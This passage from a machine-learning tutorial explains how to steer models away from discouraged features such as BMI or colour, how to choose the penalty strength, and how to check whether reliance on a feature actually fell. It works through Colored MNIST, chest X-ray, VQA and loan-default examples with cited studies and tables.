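4. Shuffle the preference by giving the same penalty factors to randomly chosen features, and repeat the whole procedure, including the tuning. If 2 of 99 shuffled preferences do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03.

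Shuffling the preferences tests whether it matters which features the person chose. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) reports that neural networks whose connections followed known biological pathways predicted no better than networks with equally few connections placed at random. In Erion and colleagues' leukaemia experiment, by contrast, randomly rewiring the gene network removed the benefit.

| With the preference, compared with no preference | Compared with shuffled preferences | Likely meaning |
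|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The data support this choice of features |
| Better | No better | The penalty helps, but not because of the features chosen |
| About equal | Better | The preference loses little accuracy, and a random one would lose more |
| About equal | No better | The data do not distinguish this preference from others |
| Worse | Either | Following the preference reduces accuracy on data like these |

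In Wang and colleagues' results on deaths in intensive care, the shuffled list lowered the AUC more than the experts' list did. This resembles the third row, but their test set was too small to be sure.

Shuffling needs enough features to choose from. With only waist and BMI, the only alternative is to reverse the preference. If one feature out of five is discouraged, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.2. The shuffled features should also resemble the real ones in how common they are and how often their values are missing. Otherwise, a list of routine measurements may beat random lists of rare diagnoses just because more patients have those measurements. Like any test on data from the same source, this test can make a preference against a misleading feature look harmful.

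## Choosing the steering strength when the training data may mislead

Colored MNIST, a data set that Blunk and colleagues used, shows how much a test on data like the training set can mislead. It consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green, each labelled by whether it is below 5. Its makers flipped a random 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label for 80% of the training images but only 50% of the test images, which is chance level.

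A model that follows colour is right 80% of the time on data like the training set and 50% of the time on the test set. A model that follows shape is right 75% of the time on both. Steering from colour to shape therefore lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on data like the training set and raises it by 25 on the test set. Using both features does not raise training accuracy above 80%, because colour is the better guess whenever the two indicate different labels.

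Real uses often fall somewhere in between. If a share s of the cases in use keep the training pattern and colour is random in the rest, the two models are equally accurate when

0.80s + 0.50(1 − s) = 0.75

The solution is s = 0.83, so steering to shape raises accuracy when fewer than about 83% of cases keep the pattern. In general, the break-even share is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 25 / (25 + 5). If the pattern reverses instead of disappearing, so that colour is right in only 20% of the other cases, the gain in those cases is 55 points and the break-even share rises to 92%.

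### Experiments with planted features

Ross and colleagues ran two early experiments of this kind in 2017. In Decoy MNIST, they put a small grey square in a random corner of each digit image. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When they penalised the network's gradients on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

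The other data set, Iris-Cancer, joined measurements of breast tumours to measurements of iris flowers. Each of the 100 cases had 30 tumour features and four flower features, and the flower's species always matched the tumour's class. The network's test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower features from the test set. With a penalty on those features, accuracy was almost the same whether they were present or not. An analyst could get the same protection in this kind of table by deleting the four flower columns.

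In 2023, Blunk and colleagues discouraged models from relying on colour in Colored MNIST, using two measures of colour's influence on the predictions. With one of these, the conditional Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which detects dependence by comparing the similarities between pairs of cases, test accuracy rose from 58% to 70%. Shape alone allows at most 75%.

The result for conditional mutual information (CMI), the bounded measure from the paper's regression experiment, is less clear because of an apparent misprint. The paper says "we do observe such a clear increase", but a "not" is probably missing after "do". The sentence contrasts CMI with the other measure, and the next paragraph describes a smaller benefit, less memorisation of the training images, "even when performed with CMI". The safest reading is that only the other measure clearly improved test accuracy.

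### Why ordinary validation picks too little steering

Analysts usually choose λ by fitting a model at several values and keeping the value that performs best on validation data. Blunk and colleagues gave their validation images the same 80% colour pattern as the training images. A colour model beats a shape model by 5 points on such data, so this method selects a λ too small to change the model's answers. Collecting more validation data with the same pattern makes this wrong choice more certain.

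If someone has recorded the misleading feature for each validation image, the analyst can use the same data to make a better choice. The analyst splits the images by whether colour matches the label, then averages the accuracy on the two groups with equal weight. A colour model gets 100% on the matching group and 0% on the other, averaging 50%, while a shape model gets 75% on both. These averages equal the test accuracies, although the analyst has used no test data.

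Choosing the steering strength is difficult because few validation cases may break the misleading pattern. If the pattern holds in 80% of 1,000 validation images, 200 images break it, and the standard error of a shape model's accuracy on them is about 3 percentage points. If it holds in 98%, only 20 images break it, and the standard error is about 10 points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) recreated such conditions with little data, a very strong misleading pattern and validation data that shared it. They found that models and settings could not be chosen reliably with so few pattern-breaking cases. They also note that earlier evaluations often had plenty of these cases for validation, which made the methods look easier to tune than they are in practice.

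Some methods do not need a record of the misleading feature during training, but their published results may still depend on one. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares several such methods and uses the record to select the final model for each one. Someone without that record should not expect the same results.

### Setting the strength without matching validation data

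Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size, which can be checked using only the training data. In their experiment, test accuracy was highest in that range. A λ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one reduced the network to random guessing.

The rule adjusts for the scale of the penalty, which varies widely. Ross and colleagues mostly used a λ of 1,000, whereas Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, needed 0.001 to balance a similar penalty on two sets of simple drawings. But the rule does not account for where people will use the model. On Colored MNIST, it would give the same λ whether all the cases in use kept the colour pattern or none did, although steering to shape lowers accuracy in the first situation and raises it in the second. The rule is best used to find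 a sensible range of λ values to try.

A small labelled sample from the setting where the model will be used is much more informative. Where colour is random, the shape and colour models give different answers for half the images, and the shape model is right in three quarters of those. About 28 labelled images are enough for the average difference in accuracy to reach twice its standard error. Detecting a 2-point difference between models that disagree on 10% of cases takes about 1,000 cases. An analyst with 50 cases should therefore compare only three or four widely spaced values of λ, and keep some cases aside to measure the accuracy of the chosen model.

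The sample also has to be varied. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) presents a method that corrects a trained model with a separate calibration set. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird, a larger and more diverse calibration set made the corrected model more robust. For the BMI model, 50 patients from one clinic may not be representative of patients at another.

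Outcomes such as heart attacks can take years to appear, but s can be estimated from cases whose outcomes are not yet known. On Colored MNIST, shape and colour indicate the same label in 65% of images when the training pattern holds and in 50% when colour is random. The rate of agreement in use therefore gives an estimate of s, provided that shape is as reliable as before. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 17 percentage points for 400 cases, but it may be enough to tell whether s is above or below 83%.

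An analyst who has no data from the setting where the model will be used can fix a limit on accuracy loss in advance, then choose the strongest steering that stays within it on ordinary validation data. The break-even calculation can supply this limit. If the analyst expects the pattern to fail in 30% of cases, and steering to gain 25 points on those cases, then a loss of up to 0.3 × 25 / 0.7 = 10.7 points on the other 70% is worth accepting. Both numbers are guesses, but writing them down lets other people dispute them. A customary limit, such as 1%, does not depend on how misleading the feature is. On Colored MNIST, it would rule out a change that loses 5 points and might gain 25.

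### Plotting accuracy against reliance

A single λ gives little idea of what other strengths would have done, so it helps to plot a curve:

1. Fit models at λ = 0 and at five or six larger values, each several times the one before. For neural networks, repeat each fit from several random starting points.
2. For every model, measure its reliance on the discouraged feature, for example by shuffling that feature.
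3. Measure accuracy and log loss on held-out data like the training set and, if possible, on a sample from the place of use.
4. Put reliance, not λ, on the horizontal axis and draw one line for each kind of data.

The table shows such a curve for Colored MNIST. The model adds the evidence from shape and colour as log odds. The odds that shape is right are 3 to 1, so its weight is ln 3 = 1.10. In training, the odds that colour is right are 4 to 1, so its unsteered weight is ln 4 = 1.39. Steering reduces the weight on colour and leaves the weight on shape fixed. Log loss is in bits.

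| Weight on colour, as a share of the unsteered weight | Accuracy, training pattern | Accuracy, random colour | Log loss, training pattern | Log loss, random colour | Log loss, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

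Accuracy changes only once, when the weight on colour drops below the weight on shape, and further steering then seems to have no effect. Log loss also reflects changes in the predicted probabilities. Where colour is random, the unsteered model's log loss is 1.07 bits, which is worse than predicting 50% for every image (1 bit). The first quarter of the reduction in colour weight raises log loss by only 0.01 bits where the pattern holds and lowers it by 0.11 bits where it does not. The last quarter raises it by 0.10 bits where the pattern holds and lowers it by 0.02 bits where it does not.

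If half the cases in use keep the pattern, colour is right in 65% of cases, so the best model gives it a weight of ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62, or 45% of the unsteered weight. Removing colour completely gives a lower log loss than no steering only if fewer than about 54% of cases keep the pattern. When the measure is accuracy, that threshold is 83%. The analyst should therefore decide which measure matters before choosing a strength.

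Curves from real data can also reveal problems:

- If accuracy falls on every kind of data while reliance stays the same, the penalty is interfering with training without steering the model.
- If accuracy in use rises and then falls as λ grows, the penalty may have begun to suppress useful features. Hong and colleagues warn that ridge-type penalties on all unlisted features shrink the genuine ones along with the misleading ones.
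- If accuracy in use rises while reliance stays the same, the improvement came from something other than the preference.

### When accuracy improves for another reason

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, looked for this last problem in chest X-rays. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test data 90% came from the other. The other task was to detect pneumonia, with a similar reversal between X-rays taken from the front and from the back. They also made versions of both tasks without any such pattern.

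For the heart task, they marked a central circle as relevant, and for pneumonia they used boxes that experts had drawn. They measured how well the pixels with the largest gradients overlapped with the marked region, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares an ordinary network with four of the methods they tried. "Masked training" shuffles the pixels outside the region during training. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the whole image and to the shuffled version. GradMask and the method from Ross and colleagues penalise gradients outside the region.

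| Method | Heart: AUC after reversal | Heart: overlap | Heart: AUC without pattern | Pneumonia: AUC after reversal | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC without pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
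| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Several methods helped after the reversal, but methods with better overlap did not reliably predict better. On pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest AUC although its overlap was slightly below the ordinary network's. GradMask had the best overlap, yet its AUC was no better than chance. Without a misleading pattern, most methods made no difference or did harm. Viviano and colleagues conclude that poor performance in a new place may not come from any particular region of the image. A hospital's equipment could, for instance, affect the contrast of the whole image, including the heart.

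With the penalty from Ross and colleagues, the AUC was well below the ordinary network's on hearts and about the same on pneumonia. The penalty hardly changed the overlap, so these results do not show what would happen if it did move the network's gradients into the marked region. The search for λ stopped at 10, and a stronger penalty might have been necessary. That could explain the lack of change on pneumonia, but not the drop on hearts.

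Viviano and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with the same reversal as the test data, an advantage most analysts lack. They caution that they studied only small medical data sets with large shifts. In their synthetic images, where the misleading feature was a box in a corner, overlap and AUC did rise together.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) gives stronger evidence, because its experiments deliberately steered models towards the wrong image regions. In visual question answering (VQA), models answer written questions about pictures. They often guess the usual answer to a type of question without using the picture, so the data set VQA-CPv2 has different common answers in training and testing. Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to prevent guessing by making the model more sensitive to regions that people consider relevant.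 Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with irrelevant and random regions. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CPv2 and on VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same.

| Regions the model learned to use | HINT: answers shift | SCR: answers shift | HINT: no shift | SCR: no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Chosen from human input | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
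| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

The choice of region made no detectable difference when the answers shifted. Both methods lowered training accuracy from 84% to about 75%, and Shrestha and colleagues argue that the models did better on the test because the methods had partly weakened their tendency to give the usual answers. To check this, they tried a penalty that used no regions and pushed the score of every possible answer towards zero on just 1% of the training examples. Test accuracy with this penalty reached 48.9%.

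The shuffled preferences described in the last section would have exposed the problem if the analyst had also compared them on shifted data. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy, since a model that has really learned to use the picture should not get much worse on its training data. This is good advice for their task but too strict as a general rule, because on Colored MNIST a model that correctly stops using colour must lose 5 points of accuracy on the training data.

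### Later replies and tests

One reply is that the models had little relevant information to use. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these models receive a processed description of the picture, which often lacks the relevant object. When they corrected for this, visual grounding methods became much more effective. An analyst should therefore check that the preferred features carry the needed information before concluding that steering doesn't work.

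Another explanation is that importance scores are a poor target for training, a criticism that *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* repeats. Tao and Shokri add that the gradients of the two loss terms can point in opposite directions and cancel each other. In their tests on small image sets, the penalty from Ross and colleagues rarely beat ordinary training. Tao and Shokri's own method alternates between updating the whole network to improve its predictions and adjusting one added layer so that the internal features of the full image resemble those of the marked region alone.

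The researchers trained networks on 50 drawings of foxes and cats, which differed only in whether the head was a triangle or a circle, and then tested them on the heads alone. Average accuracy was 59% with ordinary training, 62% with the gradient penalty and 77% with the two-step method. The two-step method also did best when they planted misleading squares in the training images. The comparison somewhat favours the two-step method, because they tried nine combinations of learning rates for it but describe no comparable search for the gradient penalty on these drawings.

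Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three misleading features: a coloured patch in a corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The feature matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. They measured reliance as a network's accuracy on images showing only the clothing minus its accuracy on images showing only the misleading feature. A network with 70% on clothing alone and 40% on the patch alone would score 30 points. It is also worth plotting the two accuracies separately, since some steering lowered both.

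Penalties on importance scores raised accuracy on shifted images by at most 1.6 points on average, even though they moved the scores towards the clothing. Training the network on an extra copy of each image, with everything except the clothing blanked out, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and usually increased reliance on the clothing. The gains were largest for strong patterns that were easy to separate from the clothing, such as the patch, and smaller for the tint, which also covers the clothing. There was no noteworthy gain without a planted feature.

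Dembinsky and colleagues chose each λ by its accuracy on the same shifted images that they used to report the gains, so the true gains are probably a little smaller. They tried only λ values from 0.05 to 1, and for some networks the penalty was up to a hundred times smaller than the cross-entropy, which is outside the range that Ross and colleagues recommend. Dembinsky and colleagues consider these values sufficient because even small ones changed the importance scores and larger ones added little. However, a λ above 1 might still have changed the predictions more.

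Delzer and Bender are more positive about corrections based on explanations, which generally outperformed other methods in their comparison. The most consistent one, counterfactual knowledge distillation, also changes the training data by adding altered copies of images to break the link between the misleading feature and the label. Newer penalties include *DISCO*, which uses a measure of conditional dependence similar in purpose to those of Blunk and colleagues.

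For her model, the doctor can create the equivalent of a blanked-out copy by duplicating the patient records and replacing every BMI with the average. Training on both the original and the altered copy forces the model to predict reasonably well without BMI but still lets it use BMI when available. The weight on the altered copy acts as the steering strength, and the doctor can choose it from the same kind of curve.

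## Checking that the model relies on the preferred features

To check whether steering has reduced a model's reliance on a feature, it is safer to change or remove the feature's information and measure how the predictions change than to recompute the feature's importance score. A lower score does not prove that the model relies less on the feature. In the earlier tree with features A and B, a multiplier cut A's total gain from 0.50 to 0.18, yet every prediction still depended entirely on A.

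### When a banned feature returns through proxies

Suppose a lender bans postcode from a model of loan default. Half the applicants live in area A, where 30% default, and half live in area B, where 10% do. The model can still use three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant rents, has no car, and has moved recently. Each is true of 80% of applicants in A and 20% in B, independently of the others, and none helps predict default once the area is known.

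Any one of these features identifies the area correctly 80% of the time. Guessing A whenever at least two of them are true is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90% of the time. The best model without postcode therefore makes these predictions:

| Features that are true | Probability of living in A | Predicted risk of default | Share of applicants in A | Share of applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
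| 3 | 98.5% | 29.7% | 51.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 26.0% | 38.4% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 14.0% | 9.6% | 38.4% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 10.3% | 0.8% | 51.2% |

Postcode is not an input, so its permutation importance, gradient and interventional SHAP values are all zero. But the average predicted risk is 26.6% in A and 13.4% in B, a gap of 13.2 points. A model with postcode would have a gap of 20 points, so excluding postcode removed only about a third of the gap.

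To detect this, the lender can train a second model, an auditor, to predict postcode from the first model's output and the true outcome. An auditor given only the true outcome does best by predicting A for defaulters and B for everyone else, which is right 60% of the time. Adding the first model's output raises its accuracy to 90%. The auditor needs the true outcome because default is more common in A, so even a perfect model's predictions would reveal something about the area.

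Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, build such an auditor into training and adjust the model until its output no longer helps the auditor. The final check then needs a newly trained auditor, because the one used in training can miss protected information that remains. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the auditor used in training stayed near chance throughout, but a newly trained classifier still recovered a substantial amount of that information. If few applicants live in A, the new auditor's log loss or AUC is more informative than its accuracy, because always guessing B would be right most of the time.

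An auditor may be able to infer the area from the model's predictions even if the model doesn't use proxies for postcode. If incomes differ between the areas and income affects default, the predictions of a model that uses income legitimately will still reveal something about the area. To check for proxies, the lender can fit another model with postcode included. In the example, the three features would lose all their weight, because they predict default only through the area, while income would keep much of its weight.

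This problem also occurs in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports that classifiers could predict sensitive characteristics from the remaining features of income, crime and credit data. On the income data, they could do so even using only features weakly correlated with those characteristics. Removing gender and race did not make the models fairer.

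A feature can also have a large weight even when the predictions do not differ across its values. In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, r is a protected yes-or-no feature, and u is a measurement that averages one unit higher when r is "yes". An ordinary logistic model gave both a weight of 0.7. After training with an auditor, the weights were 0.6 for u and −0.6 for r, so r's negative weight cancelled the difference in u between the two groups. Someone who looked only at the size of the weights would think little had changed. Deleting r from this model would bring the difference back.

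### When training has targeted the score

A low score is weaker evidence that a model ignores a feature if the model was trained to lower that score. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a BMI below 25, the other half have one above 30, and a network predicts a risk of 10% for any BMI below 27 and 30% for any BMI above it. The gradient with respect to BMI is zero for every patient, so a gradient penalty is also zero. But shuffling BMI among the patients changes the predicted risk of about half of them by 20 percentage points.

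Heo, Piratla and colleagues (*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, 2023) demonstrate a similar failure in a trained network with two input features. They penalised the gradient with respect to one feature. That feature barely affected the boundary between the classes at every training point, but the boundary curved between those points, so the predictions still depended on the feature. A strong ridge penalty on all the network's weights straightened the boundary, but such a penalty can also make the network too smooth to predict well.

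Heo and colleagues prefer to train on altered values of the unwanted feature, much like the altered patient records in the last section. This training works less well when there are many unwanted features. In one of their linear examples, 90 unwanted features are exact copies of the outcome, and one relevant feature equals the outcome plus noise with a variance of 0.1. After training with random alterations, each unwanted feature has a weight of only 0.01, but together they account for 90% of the prediction. If an analyst shuffled them one at a time, the model would seem to hardly use any of them, so the analyst should also shuffle them as a group.

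*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) compared several scores on Decoy MNIST, the digit images with misleading grey squares. The table shows the percentage of the square's pixels that each score highlighted. GradCAM scores are based on gradients at an inner layer of the network. HINT, used earlier for questions about pictures, here encourages the network to use the digit.

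| Measure | Ordinary training | Input gradient penalty | GradCAM penalty | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 40.3% |
| GradCAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 46.8% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 53.8% |
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 96.6% |

Each penalty reduced its own score almost to zero, but LIME still highlighted about a third of the square. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the networks still relied on the squares. Any remaining reliance seems to have been small, since the network with the gradient penalty was as accurate as one trained on images without squares. HINT's scores, by contrast, barely improved, although accuracy rose by almost 18 points.

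A score that training did not use is therefore better evidence than one it did use, but it can still be wrong. For these images, changing the shade of each square and counting how many answers change would be a more direct test. People can also deliberately alter a model's importance scores without changing most of its predictions.

### Known faults of the scores

Even without steering, the common scores have faults that can distort a comparison between features.

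Total split gain favours features with many possible splits. A yes-or-no feature offers one split, while a continuous feature with 1,000 different values offers 999. Even if all 999 are useless, the best of them will usually lower the training loss by chance. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, simulated ten features, of which only one, a yes-or-no feature, was weakly informative and the rest were uninformative. In forests with trees ten levels deep, total gain ranked the informative feature last in all 100 repetitions. On census data, total gain ranked a column of random numbers third out of 14 features.

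The correction uses cases that the tree did not see in training. Suppose a node has equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and a useless split happens to produce branches with 60% and 40% positive training cases. The Gini impurity falls from 0.50 to 0.48, so the feature is credited with a gain of 0.02. To correct the impurity, multiply each class's share of the training cases by its share of the new cases, add the products and subtract the sum from 1. If half the new cases in each branch are positive, the corrected impurity is 1 − (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.50, and the gain is zero. In the deep forests, this correction moved the informative feature from tenth place to an average rank of 1.7. A doctor who steers a forest from BMI towards a yes-or-no question about waist size should use a correction like this, because ordinary gain would understate the shift.

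Correlated features can share importance, or one can hide the importance of another. In the two-feature model with a correlation of 0.95, removing only BMI or only waist and refitting adds less than 0.1 to the squared error, but removing both and refitting adds 2.2. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) therefore recommends removing correlated features in pairs as well as separately.

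An irrelevant feature can even score higher than the relevant ones. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome equal to x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The two relevant features had a correlation of 0.5, and three irrelevant ones had a correlation of 0.8 with both. The irrelevant features got the highest gain in a random forest. Each has a covariance of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 with x₁ + x₂, compared with 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for each relevant feature. An irrelevant feature is therefore the better predictor on its own, so trees tend to split on it first.

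Shuffling also creates unrealistic cases, such as Hooker and Mentch's example of pregnant men. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them may be erratic. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, five features had equal effects and two of them were correlated at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger effect. Linear models kept the correct order, because they extrapolate in a straight line and the true relationship was linear.

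A conditional score reduces this problem, but the usual method of swapping residuals can still produce values outside the possible range. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) convert each feature's ranks to a normal distribution, swap the residuals, and then convert the results back, which keeps the new values within the observed range. If the dependence between the features also follows a normal pattern, the altered cases have the same distribution as real ones. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated a permutation score.

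Conditional scores measure only the information a feature doesn't share with the others, so they can be small even when the model uses the feature heavily. An analyst checking a steered model should compute both kinds of score and compare each with its value before steering.

### Local sample weighting

Fröhlich and colleagues try to prevent misleading scores during training. Their method, losaw (local sample weighting), gives cases different weights so that the feature under consideration is no longer correlated with the others. Suppose two yes-or-no features agree in 80% of cases and the outcome always equals the first. The average outcome is then 0.8 when the second feature is "yes" and 0.2 when it is "no", although the second feature has no effect of its own.

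If the features were independent, each of the four combinations would make up 25% of cases. In the data, the two combinations in which the features agree make up 40% each and the other two 10% each. Losaw therefore gives cases a weight of 25/40 = 0.625 if the features agree and 25/10 = 2.5 if they don't. The weighted average outcome is now 0.5 whether the second feature is "yes" or "no", so splitting on it would not improve a tree's predictions.

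Uneven weights make the results noisier. In this example, 1,000 weighted cases are about as informative as 640 ordinary ones. The analyst sets a minimum for this effective sample size. A low minimum separates the features better but can reduce accuracy.

In a random forest, losaw computes new weights for each candidate feature at every node. Fröhlich and colleagues compared it with an ordinary forest on simulated data, using a score that equals 1 when every relevant feature ranks above every irrelevant one. The table shows results for data with 100 features and little noise, where the outcome depends on the sum of two correlated features. R² is the share of variance that the forest explains in new cases from the same population.

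| Type of features | Training cases | Ranking score: ordinary | Ranking score: losaw | R²: ordinary | R²: losaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible values | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.885 | 0.886 |
| Three possible values | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| Continuous | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 | 0.849 | 0.845 |
| Continuous | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 | 0.885 | 0.888 |

Across all the forest simulations, the two methods' R² on such cases differed by at most 0.018. Ranking improved greatly only when several relevant features were correlated with the same irrelevant one. In simpler settings, both forests ranked the features almost perfectly.

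In neural networks, the benefit was smaller. On the hardest of three tasks, the ranking score rose from 0.970 to 0.983 and R² from 0.355 to 0.366. On the other two tasks, the rankings were already almost perfect, and R² fell by about 0.01.

All these tests used simulated data, and computing the weights takes extra time. Losaw also trains a new model, so its scores cannot show what an existing steered model relies on. Losaw is more useful before steering, when a doctor wants to know whether BMI or something correlated with it is the real predictor.

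### A checking procedure

An analyst can run the following checks on held-out cases, for both the steered model and an unsteered one.

1. Compute a score that training did not use. After a gradient penalty, for example, use permutation importance.
2. Replace the feature with noise, such as values from other patients, without refitting. Record how far the predictions move as well as how much the loss rises, because a model can use a feature without benefiting from it. Then replace closely correlated features together.
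3. Refit without the feature. If the steered model's loss is about the same as the refitted model's, it gains little from the feature's unique signal, and a ban would be simpler. Hooker and Mentch also suggest shuffling the feature before refitting, which keeps the number of features the same.
4. Repeat the training and the checks over at least ten random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation.
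5. Compare errors within subgroups, including patients for whom the preferred and discouraged features disagree.

If the reason for steering is fairness or privacy, the analyst should also train a new auditor.

Results can vary widely between random seeds. In the pneumonia experiment by Viviano and colleagues, masked training had an average AUC of 0.56 after the pattern reversed, with a standard deviation of 0.16 over ten seeds. A single run could easily have scored below chance or looked like a clear success.

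A small drop in average accuracy can also come mostly from mistakes about one group. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000, with and without an auditor for sex. The auditor lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%, but women, who made up a third of the test set, accounted for 191 of the 249 additional mistakes.

| Error rate | Women, unsteered | Women, steered | Men, unsteered | Men, steered |
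|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to be high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners predicted to be low earners | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The method made the error rates similar for both sexes, as intended, partly by making more mistakes in whichever group had fewer before. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. A lender who wrongly classifies a woman as a high earner may offer her a loan she cannot repay, while an advertiser who makes the same mistake does little harm.

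### An example report

This report uses the two-feature model with a correlation of 0.95 and a noise variance of 1. The figures are the values expected from the formulas, and the standard errors assume 2,000 test patients.

**Preference:** rely less on BMI, because it does not separate fat from muscle. The doctor stated this before fitting.

**Method:** a ridge penalty of λ = 0.0975 on BMI's weight only.

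| Check | Unsteered | Steered | Refitted without BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on BMI | 1.00 | 0.50 | None |
| Weight on waist | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Mean squared error | 1.000 | 1.024 | 1.098 |
| Increase in error (standard error) | None | 0.024 (0.007) | 0.098 (0.014) |
| Error added by shuffling BMI | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Error added by conditional shuffling of BMI | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Error added by shuffling BMI and waist together | 4.40 | 4.30 | 4.21 |
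| Error for patients with an unusual BMI for their waist | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| Share of BMI's variance an auditor can recover | 98.9% | 95.7% | 91.1% |

Steering reduced reliance on BMI by 73% when measured by ordinary shuffling and by half when measured by conditional shuffling. The model still reveals almost as much about a patient's BMI as before, because waist is a close proxy for it. This does not matter for the doctor's purpose, but it would if the aim were to keep BMI private.

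The error rose by 2.4% overall and by 14% among the roughly 5% of patients whose BMI is furthest from the value expected for their waist size. Some of these patients are muscular, and the doctor considers BMI misleading for muscular people. If she is right, the steered model should do better for them in the clinic where she plans to use it, so she should check the predictions for these patients first when new data arrive.
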